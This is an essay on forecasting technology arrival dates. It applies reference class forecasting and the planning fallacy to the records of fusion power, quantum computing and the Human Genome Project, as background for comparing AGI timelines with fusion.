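# Technologies that arrived ahead of forecast, and what they imply for comparing AI with fusion

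## Forecasts, plans and reference classes

Fusion power is the usual example of a technology whose predicted arrival keeps moving back. Physicists have worked for decades on reactors that would make electricity by merging light atomic nuclei, and nobody yet sells power from one. People who doubt that artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches humans at most tasks) is near often cite fusion. Chambers (2026), in *Perpetually 5 to 10 Years Away*, expects AGI, like fusion, to always be a few years off. A post on the discussion forum LessWrong, *agi is at least as far away as nuclear fusion*, argues that engineers know in detail what a fusion reactor requires and still need at least 15 years, while nobody has a comparable theory of AGI. People who expect fast progress respond with examples of technologies that advanced quickly. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, a 2026 essay, cites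 solar power, whose growth repeatedly exceeded published projections. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, as O'Keefe (2007) reported in *The smartest (or the nuttiest) futurist on earth*, liked to cite the Human Genome Project, which by his account was 1 per cent complete after seven years and finished after seven more years of doubling. Kurzweil described this as "right on schedule" rather than early. The COVID-19 vaccines also have a reputation for fast development.

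Both sides of this dispute forecast from past cases. Psychologists have studied how to do this well and why people rarely do it without being prompted.

### The curriculum and the planning fallacy

In *Beware the 'inside view'*, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman traces the idea to an embarrassing experience of his own. In the 1970s he persuaded officials at Israel's Ministry of Education that high schools needed a course in judgement and decision making, and assembled a team to write it. After about a year of Friday afternoon meetings, the team had a detailed outline, a couple of chapters and a few trial lessons, and everyone felt the work was going well. Kahneman then asked each member to write down, privately, how long they would need to hand the ministry a finished draft. The answers clustered around two years, ranging from one and a half to two and a half.

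One member, Seymour Fox, was dean of the Hebrew University's School of Education and knew of other teams that had written a curriculum from scratch. Kahneman asked him how those teams had fared from the same stage. Fox said that about 40 per cent had never finished and that, as far as he could recall, the others had taken seven to ten years. When Kahneman asked how the present team compared with them, Fox rated it slightly below average. The members discussed this for a few minutes and carried on as before. They finished the book eight years later, after Kahneman had left the country and the ministry had lost its enthusiasm, and nobody ever used it.

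Fox, like everyone else, had guessed about two years. He already knew the relevant history, but it did not affect his estimate until Kahneman asked about it.

Kahneman and his colleague Amos Tversky later named the two ways of estimating. The inside view is a forecast based on the details of the case, such as the chapters already written, the pace so far and the steps that remain. The outside view is a forecast based on the outcomes of similar past cases, which are called the reference class. The frequency of an outcome in that class is its base rate. In the story, the reference class is the teams Fox could remember, and the base rate of failure is 40 per cent. A forecaster who knew nothing else would give the team about a 60 per cent chance of finishing the book within ten years, and almost no chance of finishing it within two and a half.

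The story is weak evidence that the outside view works, because Fox's figures came from one man's memory and Kahneman himself calls the accuracy of the forecast a fluke. But it illustrates the planning fallacy well. Kahneman and Tversky (1977) used that term in *Intuitive Prediction*, a report for the US Department of Defense, for planners' tendency to underestimate the time and cost of their own projects even when similar projects overran.

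Kahneman and Tversky explained planners' tendency to underestimate completion times partly by arithmetic. A building opens on time only if no supplier is late, nobody strikes and the weather holds. Each mishap is unlikely, but many are possible. If ten independent things could go wrong and each had a one in ten chance, the chance that at least one would go wrong is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 per cent. People do not intuitively combine risks in this way. Allowing extra time rarely solves the problem, because planners start from a schedule in which nothing goes wrong and adjust it too little. They also noted that the bias often persists when planners are penalised for underestimating, so wishful thinking cannot be the whole cause.

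Later experiments by the psychologists Buehler, Griffin and Ross fit this account. *Inside/Outside View*, a LessWrong reference entry, summarises two of them. In one, Japanese students expected on average to finish their essays ten days before the deadline, but finished one day before it. They also said they had finished similar work in the past an average of one day before the deadline. In the other, students who had to picture where, when and how they would do their Christmas shopping expected to finish more than a week before Christmas, while a control group expected to finish four days before. Both groups finished three days before, so picturing the details had made the forecast less accurate.

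### Forecasting from a reference class

Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to project management*, describes how he and his colleagues turned the outside view into a routine for transport planners, under the name reference class forecasting. The British government adopted it for large transport projects in 2004. With the final adjustment set out separately, the procedure runs as follows:

1. Choose a reference class of past cases. It has to be broad enough to yield meaningful statistics and narrow enough that its members resemble the new case.
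2. Tabulate how those cases turned out, as a full distribution and with the failures included.
3. Place the new case in that distribution. If the forecaster knows nothing that sets it apart, the best guess is the typical outcome of the class, and the uncertainty is the spread of the class.
4. Adjust for what is special about the case, as far as evidence supports the adjustment.

*Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013) describes finding past projects with valid data as the hardest and most time-consuming part of reference class forecasting. Once the data are tabulated, they are simple to apply. Flyvbjerg used data on 172 completed roads to derive the rule that a sponsor who will accept a 20 per cent risk of overrun should raise a £100 million budget to £132 million.

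For the adjustment, Kahneman and Tversky gave a formula. Let *m* be the average of the class, *g* the expert's intuitive guess, and *ρ* the correlation between such guesses and actual outcomes, a measure of how predictable this kind of thing is. The corrected estimate is

*m* + *ρ*(*g* − *m*).

Their example is a publisher who expects a book to sell 12,000 copies when books of its type average 4,000. Suppose that, given two manuscripts, the publisher could pick the better seller 80 per cent of the time. A rough estimate of *ρ*, the correlation between guesses and sales, is 2 × 0.8 − 1 = 0.6, and the corrected forecast is 4,000 + 0.6 × 8,000 = 8,800 copies. If guesses had no relation to sales, *ρ* would be zero and the publisher should predict 4,000 for every book. The range of uncertainty narrows much more slowly than people expect as *ρ* rises. Under standard assumptions, the range for one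 book is √(1 − *ρ*²) times as wide as the range for the class, so a correlation of 0.4 narrows it by only 8 per cent.

The formula assumes that the guess at least reflects how the case ranks within its class. For example, an editor who likes a manuscript better than 95 per cent of its rivals would predict sales in the top 5 per cent. The curriculum team's guess did not meet even this condition, because the team expected to finish faster than any team Fox could recall, although he ranked it slightly below average.

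Adjustment can also bring the bias back, because nearly every planner can name something that makes the present project better than its predecessors. Flyvbjerg would let managers use a smaller uplift only if they have evidence that they estimate significantly better than their colleagues did on the past projects. The *Report for the Edinburgh Tram Inquiry* (2018) warns that a downward adjustment without objective evidence may reintroduce optimism.

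The first step in reference class forecasting, choosing the class, is difficult for new technologies. Kahneman and Tversky listed the date of an effective cure for leukaemia among problems so nearly unique that little or no relevant record exists. Where a record does exist, there are usually several possible classes, and choosing among them involves a trade-off. One of their remedies was to compare a different quantity. Development projects in unrelated fields can be compared by the percentage by which each exceeded its budget, even though their costs can't sensibly be compared. In the same way, a fusion reactor and a vaccine can be compared by the number of years between promise and delivery. That number reflects how realistic the forecasters were at least as much as how difficult the technology was, and arguments that compare AI with fusion tend to conflate the two.

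The method also has a known weakness with early arrivals. As Kahneman and Tversky conceded, estimates that stay close to the class average will almost never predict an outcome outside the recorded range. They replied that a fallible forecaster can catch a few exceptional cases only by wrongly declaring many ordinary ones exceptional. That is a good defence of the method as a general policy, but it is little help to someone who suspects that the case at hand is an exception.

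### What counts as ahead of forecast

A plan is what someone intends to do, a forecast is what someone expects to happen, and a scenario is what would happen if stated assumptions held. A builder can plan to finish in June while expecting to finish in September. An energy agency can calculate how many heat pumps a country would install under present subsidies without predicting that the subsidies will last. On a chart, though, all three look like a line that ends in a number. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* treats the solar lines on its chart as predictions, although they come from the *World Energy Outlook*, an annual International Energy Agency publication that sets out scenarios.

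Forecasters can also confuse plans or scenarios with forecasts in their own thinking. Kahneman and Tversky described experts who estimate a firm's future revenue by tacitly assuming normal conditions, and who protest that "all bets are off" if war or depression comes. These experts are in effect presenting a scenario as a forecast. Kahneman and Lovallo, in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (1993), blamed over-optimistic forecasts on the inside view, which anchors predictions on plans and scenarios, so that a team expects to achieve what it plans.

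A technology arrives early when it reaches an outcome before the date, below the cost or above the quantity given in an identified earlier forecast. A project can beat a forecast on one of these measures and miss it on another, for example by overspending to finish early. A claim of early arrival needs a named forecaster, the date of the forecast and a milestone definition, meaning the condition that counts as arrival. Some famous predictions are too vague to test this way. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, could find no explicit timeline in the AI pioneer Herbert Simon's claim that machines would match the range of the human mind "in a visible future", so no outcome could count as early or late against it.

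An invented example shows how much these details matter. In 2010 a shipyard promises a port city a battery-powered ferry by 2016, for 80 million euros. The same year, an independent engineer looks at how long other new types of ship took and forecasts 2022. In 2015, with the hull unfinished, the shipyard moves its date to 2020. The ferry carries its first paying passengers in 2019 and has cost 110 million euros. It is three years late by the original promise, one year early by the revised one and three years early by the engineer's forecast. If the milestone is a full daily timetable, which starts only in 2023, the ferry is late by all three. And if the city had projected 200,000 passengers in the first year and 500,000 turned up, a newspaper could truthfully report that the ferry was ahead of forecast, even though it was late and over budget.

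Even Kahneman's story is ambiguous about when to start counting. He asked Fox how much longer the other teams had needed, which implies counting from the moment he asked. Yet he also writes that nobody was willing to invest "six more years", which matches Fox's minimum of seven only if the count began about a year earlier, when the team started work. That year hardly matters for a forecast that was wrong by six years, but it would matter a good deal for a project that counts as early only because it beat its forecast by two.

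One early arrival does not show that a forecaster was biased. If a forecaster gives dates that events are equally likely to come before or after, and judges those odds well, half the events will come early. An outcome outside the forecaster's whole stated range is stronger evidence, but people draw such ranges far too narrowly. In the studies that Kahneman and Tversky surveyed, the true value typically fell outside people's 98 per cent ranges more than a quarter of the time, instead of the expected 2 per cent.

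Who made the forecast also matters. Planners are prone to the planning fallacy, and they may benefit from an optimistic forecast. Flyvbjerg distinguishes optimism bias, which is self-deception, from strategic misrepresentation, in which promoters deliberately understate costs and overstate benefits to win approval ahead of rivals. He argues that errors caused by bad data or crude models would average out near zero and shrink as methods improved, but errors in transport forecasts have done neither. However, planners also have some control over the result. A team that is running late can spend more or cut the scope to meet its deadline, and a team that fears punishment for lateness can choose an easy date at the start.

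Outside forecasters control none of these things and usually have less at stake in the project's approval. Their errors come from the reference class or trend they chose and the conditions they assumed, and can make a forecast too early or too late. *Why The World Is Underestimating AI Progress* argues that people extend straight lines where growth is exponential, and gives solar power as an example. This is an advocate's claim, unsupported by measurements, but the error it describes would make forecasts too late, which the planning fallacy would never do. A project may finish early because of its budget, its scope or a generous deadline, but when a technology arrives before an outsider predicted, the first thing to examine is the assumptions behind the forecast.

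## The forecasting record of fusion power and quantum computing

No forecast date for a working fusion power plant has yet been met. Early forecasts simply gave a date, but from the 1970s onwards they usually assumed funding that governments then failed to provide, so separating bad forecasting from missing money takes some work.

### Fusion's dates since 1955

Homi Bhabha, the physicist who chaired India's Atomic Energy Commission, made the best-known early forecast in 1955, at the first Atoms for Peace conference. He predicted that fusion would generate electricity within a couple of decades, according to the trade magazine Modern Power Systems. When a journalist asked him at the next conference how long it would now take, he answered "Twenty minus two", which left his predicted date about the same. *Om 30 år får vi fusionsenergi, lyder det hvert år* ("In 30 years we'll have fusion energy,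 they say every year"), an article in the Danish engineering newspaper Ingeniøren, lists a 1958 forecast by the British Nobel laureate John Cockcroft that implied a date of 1978.

Neither date was close to correct. According to the US Energy Research and Development Administration's *Fusion Power by Magnetic Confinement Program Plan* (1976), the fuel ions in a typical experiment reached 0.5 to 1.5 keV (the unit in which plasma physicists measure temperature), but a reactor needed about 10. Experimenters were heating the fuel with beams of about 0.3 megawatts, and a reactor might need 100. Bhabha has a possible defence, because he predicted "a method" for releasing fusion energy under control (*Fusion history beyond the fiascos*), which is less than a power station. Experiments in the 1970s did release some fusion energy, though always far less than they consumed.

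The next round of forecasts was no better. Science News' *50 years on, nuclear fusion still hasn't delivered clean energy* reprints a 1968 article headed "Power within 30 years", meaning by 1998. The physicist Richard Post discussed fusion's prospects in *Fusion* (Post, 1971), an article for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. His chart put commercial fusion at 1990, although he labelled it "An Optimist's Fusion Power Timetable", as OODA Loop's *Fusion forever the energy of tomorrow* points out.

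American officials also set dates for an easier milestone, scientific feasibility, which roughly means getting more energy out of the fusion reactions than goes in. Rowberg (2000), in *Congress and the Fusion Energy Sciences Program*, traced these dates through four decades of congressional reports. In 1967 the Atomic Energy Commission was aiming for 1977 or 1978. In 1971 it told Congress that 1980 was possible, given adequate funding. Scientists reached the milestone in December 2022, 42 years after 1980, if the energy going in is only what the lasers deliver to the fuel. Nobody has reached it yet if that energy includes everything the installation draws.

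According to an old joke, fusion is 30 years away and always will be. Turchi (2022), drawing on 60 years in the field, suggested in *Fusion power's future* that the predicted wait instead matched the age of the programmes, so that when they were 20 years old the reactor was 20 years away. Dated forecasts fit this pattern only loosely, since Bhabha and Post each expected a wait of about 20 years at very different ages of the programme. But the waits did get longer. By 1984 US officials were speaking of 40 to 50 years, and a government advisory committee, FPAC (1990), planned for a demonstration plant by 2025 and a commercial one by 2040. Between 1955 and 1990, the expected date of practical fusion power moved about 65 years later. Turchi adds that engineers used to tell the same joke about electric rocket engines, which now propel hundreds of spacecraft.

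### The 1976 plan and the money that followed

ERDA's plan is the document quoted most often in arguments about whether fusion is late because someone made a mistake. Its planners wrote that the need for fusion, the priority it deserved and its funding were "finally decided by others", so they drew up five programmes, called Logics, for different levels of support. Each had a different date for a demonstration reactor, which was meant to prove the technology before utilities bought it.

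| Programme | Demonstration reactor | Total cost from 1978, in 1978 dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Logic I, level-of-effort research | "might never be built" | no total |
| Logic II, moderately expanding | 2005 | $16.2 billion |
| Logic III, aggressive | 1998 | $15.5 billion |
| Logic IV, accelerated | 1993 | $14.8 billion |
| Logic V, maximum effective effort | about 1990 | $20.1 billion |

The faster plan, Logic IV, would have cost less in total than Logic II because it would have funded the laboratories for fewer years, but it would have needed much more money per year, with a peak of $1.3 billion in 1990.

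The administration chose a slower pace than the planners' reference case, Logic III. Congress objected, and in the Magnetic Fusion Energy Engineering Act of 1980 it set 2000 as the target date for a demonstration reactor. But Congress never appropriated the money the Act authorised. According to *Historical Perspective on the United States Fusion Program*, the government never implemented the Act's provisions because the energy crisis that had prompted the Act was ending as President Carter signed it.

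*OFES and DP Budgets for Fusion, 1953-2002* lists actual US spending with inflation factors, so the gap can be calculated. In 1978 dollars, the magnetic fusion programme received $332 million in 1978 and about $327 million in 1979, slightly more than Logic II called for. From 1980 it received less than that plan required every year. By 1990 it was getting about $173 million, when Logic II required $613 million and Logic III $746 million. Between 1978 and 1998, the years in which Logic III was supposed to produce a reactor, the government spent about $4.6 billion, or 30 per cent of the planned sum.

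Advocates of fusion blame its delay on low funding. In Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review* (2022), an anonymous plasma physicist writes that actual US funding has been lower than the "fusion never" plan (Logic I), and that fusion hasn't arrived because "we, as a civilization, never decided that it was a priority". ERDA tabulated yearly budgets only for Logics II to V, so the comparison with Logic I depends on reading a graph. Even without that comparison, funding fell well short of every programme that had a target date.

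Each Logic was a scenario, and none of the four that ended in a reactor happened. If a conditional forecast can be wrong only when its condition is met, the 1998 date would be untested, whereas Bhabha's unconditional 1975 date was wrong. FPAC's date for a demonstration plant would also be untested, because its plan required an immediate rise in funding, and funding fell by about a third in real terms over the next six years.

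The funding shortfall excuses ERDA's planners more than it excuses anyone who took 1998 as the expected date. Predicting in 1976 when fusion would arrive required forecasting the budget as well as the physics, and the budget forecast was arguably easier to doubt.

The untested plan may also have been wrong, and its early years offer a partial test. From 1978 to 1984 Congress provided about 89 per cent of what Logic II required. If the plan had been sound, a demonstration reactor should have been a little more than 21 years away in 1984. Yet Rowberg reports that that year the House Committee on Appropriations was worried by Energy Department statements that practical fusion power was 40 to 50 years off. The milestones differ somewhat, and officials may already have expected smaller budgets, but a funding shortfall of about a tenth hardly explains a delay of two decades or more. Target dates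 had also slipped while funding was growing quickly. In 1974 the Atomic Energy Commission moved its demonstration reactor from the mid-1990s to the late 1990s, at the start of a rise that increased real funding sixfold between 1973 and 1977.

Technical difficulty also contributed to the lack of funding. According to Rowberg, an apparent turning point in Congress was the realisation that a commercial plant was at least several decades off. Its members stopped mentioning target dates in the late 1980s, pushed the programme towards basic science and began to cut its budget. He thinks the cost of carrying on for another 40 to 50 years was probably a major reason. The physics also made progress expensive, because it required ever larger machines. According to Astral Codex Ten's physicist, the standard measure of performance, which combines the density, temperature and confinement time of the fuel,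 doubled every 1.8 years from 1970 to 2000. It then stalled because researchers had done what they could with medium-sized machines and no country would pay for a large one alone.

Conn (1999), in *Reflections on Fusion's History*, puts more weight on outside events. He argues that every major upturn and downturn in the programme followed an external event, often a global one, and that scientific achievement alone never produced a sustained rise in support. The budgets do track the oil crisis and its end. Both accounts can be true, since the end of the energy crisis removed the urgency and the receding dates made fusion easy to cut. The record can't show what Logic III would have achieved with its full budget, but it suggests that the reactor would still have been late, though probably by less.

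### Where fusion stands in 2026

The best news since then came from the National Ignition Facility (NIF), a California laser laboratory that mainly supports nuclear weapons research. In 2010 its director, Ed Moses, said its approach could produce "clean fusion power this decade", according to Long Now's *A fusion breakthrough a lesson on the pace of progress*. It didn't, but in December 2022 NIF achieved ignition. Its lasers compressed a pellet of hydrogen fuel until the fusion reactions sustained themselves, releasing more energy than the lasers had delivered to the target. Becker (2025) reported in *Nuclear fusion is the tech that could power AI* that NIF had repeated this five times by May 2025. Its best shot, in April 2025, released 8.6 megajoules, about four times the laser energy.

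NIF is still far from being a power plant, according to the Belfer Center's *Notes on the Recent Hype about Imminence of Commercial Fusion Energy* (2024, updated January 2026) by John Holdren, a plasma physicist by training who was President Obama's science adviser. If the energy from NIF's record shot were converted to electricity, it would yield about an eightieth of the electricity the shot consumed. NIF manages two shots on a good day, while a power plant would need about ten a second. Each fuel pellet cost around $10,000 when Holdren last checked, and a power plant would need pellets that cost no more than a few cents.

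Holdren thinks the other main approach, the tokamak, is closer but still far off. A tokamak holds hot fuel in a doughnut-shaped magnetic field. The best tokamak result with reactor fuel came in late 2023 from the Joint European Torus in England, which averaged 11.6 megawatts of fusion power for six seconds while drawing about 500 megawatts of electricity. Holdren estimates that it fell short of true break-even by a factor of about 70. A commercial reactor would also have to run almost continuously, breed its own tritium (a scarce form of hydrogen) and withstand neutrons that weaken most structural materials. Holdren says he would bet against a successful commercial reactor before 2050, though he says he hasn't followed the field closely since 2017.

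ITER, the large international tokamak under construction in France, has also repeatedly fallen behind schedule. In 2022, Astral Codex Ten's reviewer gave 2025 as the date of its first experiments. By May 2025, Becker put its completion at around 2034 and a power plant based on its results no earlier than the 2050s. Under the schedule the project announced in 2024, ITER will not run on deuterium and tritium, the fuel a reactor would use, until 2039. Governments representing about half the world's population have funded ITER for decades. Some of the delay reflects the difficulty of running such a large collaboration, but it is still evidence against the idea that a bigger budget alone would have kept fusion on time.

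Private companies promise more, and Becker counted at least half a dozen that expected to put fusion power on the grid within roughly ten years. Commonwealth Fusion Systems expected to complete its SPARC tokamak in 2026, a year later than it had planned in 2022. Pacific Fusion was aiming for net energy in the early 2030s. Helion said in 2021 that it would demonstrate net electricity by 2024. No demonstration followed, but it still promised to supply Microsoft by 2028. Alberto Loarte, who heads ITER's science division, told Becker that fusion machines have always taken 10 to 15 years from start-up to approach their best performance. None of the company schedules includes that much time after start-up.

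The optimists and pessimists disagree less than their dates suggest. Astral Codex Ten's physicist gave an 80 per cent chance of "getting fusion" by 2035, which meant either selling fusion power or building a device whose fuel releases more than five times the energy put into it, steadily or in shots about a second apart. Holdren's 2050 date is for a commercially successful plant, so both forecasts could be right.

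### Quantum computing

Quantum computing has a much shorter record. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a quantum computer could factor large numbers efficiently, which would break widely used encryption. Such a computer is hard to build because quantum bits, or qubits, constantly make errors. Spreading one "logical" qubit across many physical ones makes it reliable, because the errors can be corrected as they happen.

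The oldest useful forecasts are about error correction. US government research agencies commissioned a roadmap in the early 2000s whose goals for 2007 included repeatedly correcting errors in a single logical qubit. It set a more elaborate form of correction as a goal for 2012. Small demonstrations followed, but researchers at Honeywell did not report repeated correction of both basic types of error until 2021, using a trapped-ion machine. On a strict definition, the 2007 goal was met about 14 years late. These were targets for a research programme, though, so they share some of the ambiguity of ERDA's dates.

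In 2017 Masoud Mohseni and colleagues at Google argued in *Nature* that small quantum devices, without full error correction, could bring commercial returns within about five years. By 2022 several companies were selling access to quantum computers, but nobody had publicly shown one solving a commercially valuable problem better than an ordinary computer could. The forecast failed unless selling access counts as a commercial return.

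In its 2020 roadmap, by contrast, IBM promised processors with 127 qubits in 2021, 433 in 2022 and 1,121 in 2023, and it delivered all three on schedule. It could do so partly because a manufacturer largely controls how many physical qubits it builds, though that number indicates little about whether the machine can do useful work.

Error correction has since begun to work as the theory predicts. In December 2024 Google reported that on Willow, its 105-qubit chip, each step up in the number of physical qubits encoding a logical qubit roughly halved the error rate. On earlier hardware, adding qubits had tended to raise it. In November 2025 Quantinuum announced a 98-qubit machine on which it had computed with 48 error-corrected logical qubits. These machines are still small. Craig Gidney of Google estimated in 2025 that breaking a standard 2,048-bit encryption key would take just under a million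 physical qubits working for less than a week. IBM has promised a machine for 2029 with 200 logical qubits that can run 100 million operations, and Google has set the same year as its target for a useful error-corrected computer.

Some forecasts about quantum computing have not come true on time, but unlike fusion, the field has no long record of missed dates for a large, useful machine. The best-known company target dates for one are in 2029. If companies miss them, quantum computing will start to look like fusion in the 1970s, when the first promised dates arrived. For now, calling quantum computing late mostly means that it is unfinished after about 30 years.

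## The Human Genome Project, finished before its deadline

The Human Genome Project was an international effort, led from the United States, to read the roughly 3 billion chemical letters, or bases, in human DNA. At the outset its leaders told Congress that it would cost about $3 billion in 1991 dollars and be complete by the end of 2005. On 14 April 2003 the US National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI), which ran the American side with the Department of Energy, announced that the project was complete and had cost $2.7 billion, also in 1991 dollars. According to NHGRI's *International Consortium Completes Human Genome Project* (2003), that was two and a half years early.

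The 2005 deadline doesn't seem to have been easy. Issues in Science and Technology's *Notes from a Revolution* describes opponents who argued that biologists lacked the technology to finish in a reasonable time. Bruce Alberts, who chaired the committee that recommended the project in 1988, said in 2003 that the committee hadn't been sure 99.9 per cent accuracy was possible. Three years in, the project's own directors had doubts about the pace.

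### Maps before sequence

Sequencing machines of the time could read only a few hundred letters at a stretch. Because human DNA is full of near-identical repeats, these short readings were of little use unless biologists knew where each one belonged. The planners therefore started by mapping the genome. *Understanding Our Genetic Inheritance* (1990), a joint plan by the U.S. Department of Energy and the National Institutes of Health, budgeted about $200 million a year for about 15 years. It scheduled only 10 million letters of human sequence for the first five years, a third of one per cent of the genome.

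Much of the early work went into making two maps. A genetic map orders markers along each chromosome, based on how often relatives inherit them together. A physical map shows the distances between landmarks, which are short sequences that occur only once in the genome. The planners wanted a landmark about every 100,000 letters.

The mapping exceeded its goals. According to Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *U.S. Human Genome Project Research Goals*, the project had a genetic map with 3,000 markers in September 1994, against a goal of 600 to 1,500, and 52,000 physical landmarks by October 1998, against a goal of 30,000.

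Collins and Galas (1993), in *A New Five-Year Plan for the U.S. Human Genome Project*, warned that laboratories would not be able to sequence DNA fast enough to cover the whole genome. Francis Collins led the genome programme at the National Institutes of Health, and David Galas had overseen the one at the Department of Energy. They estimated that finishing by 2005 would require spending $100 million a year on sequencing technology alone, starting immediately. The project was already underfunded, receiving about $171 million in 1993 against a projected need of $219 million.

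At this point the project looked a little like the fusion programme. The yearly figures in the U.S. Department of Energy's *Human Genome Project Budget* show that from 1991 to 1995 it received about 86 per cent of what its planners had projected. Fusion received a similar share of Logic II's budget in its early years. But fusion's budget then shrank, while the genome budget grew every year, reaching $304 million in 1998 and $437 million in 2003.

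### Six per cent at half-time

By the late 1990s the public laboratories had settled on a method called clone-by-clone sequencing. Two of them, the Sanger Centre near Cambridge and Washington University in St. Louis, described it in *Toward a Complete Human Genome Sequence* (1998).

The project's scientists first copied human DNA inside bacteria, in stretches of up to about 200,000 letters called clones. They cut each clone with enzymes, which gave a characteristic pattern of fragment lengths. They compared these patterns and the mapped landmarks to find which clones overlapped, then chose a set that covered the region with as little duplication as possible.

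They then broke each chosen clone into pieces of about 2,000 letters and read pieces at random until they had covered each letter six or seven times on average. Software assembled the readings into two to ten unbroken runs that together covered about 95 per cent of the clone. In the last stage, called finishing, staff ordered extra readings to close the gaps and checked doubtful letters by eye. Because each clone already had a place on the map, laboratories in different countries could divide the chromosomes among themselves without repeating much of each other's work.

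In 1995 the same two laboratories had proposed sequencing the genome to 99.9 per cent accuracy by 2005 with existing technology. After international discussion, the consortium adopted a stricter standard of 99.99 per cent, or one error in 10,000 letters, with no gaps.

The midpoint between the official start in October 1990 and the end of 2005 was May 1998. The counts below come from the two laboratories' paper, NHGRI (1999), and a genome researcher's unofficial tally, published as Strategic Genomics' *Methods* and *How much of the human genome has been sequenced?*

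| Date | Finished human sequence, worldwide | Share of 3.1 billion letters |
|---|---|---|
| September 1998 | 190 million letters | 6% |
| September 1999 | 429 million | 14% |
| March 2000 | 571 million | 18% |
| May 2004 | 2,851 million | 92% |

A few months after the halfway point of the project's schedule, laboratories had finished 6 per cent of the genome. The Sanger Centre and Washington University had produced about half of that, including 60 million letters in the previous year. If the rest of the world was matching them, global output was about 120 million letters a year, and at that rate the remainder would have taken more than 20 years. The two laboratories still called the prospects of finishing by 2005 "excellent", because they expected their own output to rise to between 150 and 200 million letters a year. They also admitted that costs had fallen more slowly than they had predicted.

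Others were less sure. In 1998 the researcher who kept the tally bet another researcher, Trey Ideker, on how much sequence would exist at the end of 2005. According to Strategic Genomics' *When will the human genome project be complete?*, they set the terms to reflect their shared view of the odds, because it wasn't clear that the project would meet its goal.

Then output rose steeply. If the 2004 count is close to what existed in April 2003, laboratories finished about four times as much in the last three years as in the previous nine and a half. From September 1998 to the end of the project, the finished total doubled about every 14 months. Kurzweil's account of steady doubling gets the general pattern right but overstates the project's length by more than a year.

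The rise owed more to the falling cost of each letter than to extra money, since US spending grew by less than half between 1998 and 2003. Older machines separated DNA fragments in slabs of gel, which technicians had to pour and load by hand. From about 1999, laboratories switched to machines that loaded samples automatically and drew the fragments through thin reusable tubes called capillaries. Large laboratories paid about 50 cents for each finished letter in 1998, and the Sanger Centre and Washington University hoped to get below 25 cents within five years. By November 2002, according to Oak Ridge National Laboratory, the cost was under 9 cents, and laboratories could sequence more than 1.4 billion letters a year, nearly three times the goal for annual output.

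Costs kept falling after the project ended. In 2003 NHGRI called for technology that could sequence any person's genome for less than $1,000. According to its records, sequencing a human genome cost about $95 million in 2001, $10 million in 2007 and $500 in 2022. The steepest drop came after 2007, when laboratories adopted machines that read millions of DNA fragments in parallel. The later figures are for sequencing another person with the finished genome as a guide, which is easier, so they don't mean that anyone could have repeated the original project for $500.

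### The rival and the new deadline

In May 1998 the biologist Craig Venter announced a private venture, later named Celera, that aimed to produce a version of the genome four years before the public deadline. Its backer, Perkin-Elmer, made sequencing machines, including the new capillary ones. Venter planned to skip the clone maps, break the whole genome into small pieces, and have computers put them back together. Smaglik (1998), in *Human Genome Project Deadline Moves Up Two Years, to 2003*, reported that scientists on the public project expected him to produce at best a rough draft with many holes, and that they denied the two efforts were racing.

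That September the public project's leaders brought their deadline forward to the end of 2003. They also planned a "working draft" that, together with the finished sequence, would cover at least 90 per cent of the genome by the end of 2001, about when Celera expected to finish. A few months later they moved the draft's deadline to spring 2000. The Scientist's *Genome Project Moves Up Deadline for 'Working Draft'* described private efforts as "nipping at" the project's heels.

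It is hard to say how much of this was a response to Celera. According to NHGRI's *Genome Project Leaders Announce Intent to Finish Sequencing the Human Genome* (1998), the new plan came out of a year-and-a-half review, which must have begun before Venter's announcement. Collins also credited the second change to the draft's due date to a successful pilot phase. But adding a draft due at nearly the same time as Celera's looks like a response to competition, and Smaglik described it as one.

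The draft used the early, fast part of the method and left most of the finishing work for later. According to the U.S. Department of Energy, laboratories deposited their second billion letters of DNA only four months after the first, and the draft cost $250 million worldwide. The Sanger Centre's *Public consortium launches final phase of human genome sequencing* (2000) reported that the consortium had assembled 85 per cent of the genome by May 2000 but finished only about 20 per cent.

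On 26 June 2000 the public project and Celera announced their drafts together at the White House. The public draft covered 90 per cent of the gene-containing part of the genome and had about 150,000 gaps. Both teams published in the same week of February 2001. Celera had used the public project's data in its assembly, so we can't tell from its result how well its method would have worked alone.

The draft made the public project's leaders too optimistic about the remaining work. In its June announcement, NHGRI (2000) predicted that the final sequence would probably arrive "considerably ahead" of the 2003 target. It arrived in April 2003, two years and eight months before the original deadline and eight months before the one set in 1998. The second margin was smaller than the leaders had expected.

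### Whether it was under budget

The $0.3 billion saving is less certain than the early finish because it depends on how spending is adjusted for inflation. Without adjustment, US spending from 1991 to 2003 was about $3.6 billion. Adjusted using consumer prices, that is about $3 billion in 1991 dollars, the same as the original estimate. NHGRI probably got its lower figure by using an index that rose faster, such as one for biomedical research costs, or by counting the years differently.

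Even by NHGRI's figure of $2.7 billion, the project saved money mainly by finishing early. At the planned $200 million a year, twelve and a half years of work would have cost $2.5 billion, slightly less than the project spent. NHGRI's figure also leaves out other countries' contributions. In 1998 the US agencies expected to produce only 60 to 70 per cent of the sequence. The rest would come from other partners, including the Sanger Centre, which was funded by the Wellcome Trust, a British charity.

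The project's $2.7 billion paid not only for sequencing a human genome but also for mapping, new technology, research on mice, flies, worms and yeast, and studies of the ethical and legal issues. The Department of Energy describes human sequencing as only a small fraction of the budget.

### What "complete" meant

The consortium's 2003 standard for a "finished" sequence allowed no more than one error in 10,000 letters, and gaps only in regions that existing technology couldn't read reliably. The project had sequenced about 99 per cent of the gene-containing regions to this standard, with fewer than 400 gaps. The consortium published a detailed account in *Nature* in October 2004, reporting 2.85 billion letters, 341 gaps and about one error in 100,000 letters, a tenth of the error rate allowed.

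The 99 per cent figure leaves out most of the densely packed, highly repetitive DNA, such as the centromeres, where the two copies of a duplicated chromosome stay joined before a cell divides. The finished sequence covered about 92 per cent of the whole genome.

Filling in the rest took another 19 years. In March 2022 the Telomere-to-Telomere Consortium published in *Science* a sequence of 3.055 billion letters that had no gaps and supplied the remaining 8 per cent. The consortium used newer machines that could read tens of thousands of letters at a time, enough to span many of the repeats. It also used an unusual cell line whose two sets of chromosomes were almost identical, which made the repeats easier to assemble. That cell line had no Y chromosome, and researchers did not publish a complete Y until 2023.

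The Human Genome Project can be read as having met its preset goals early, or as having promised a complete genome by 2005 that arrived more than 16 years late.

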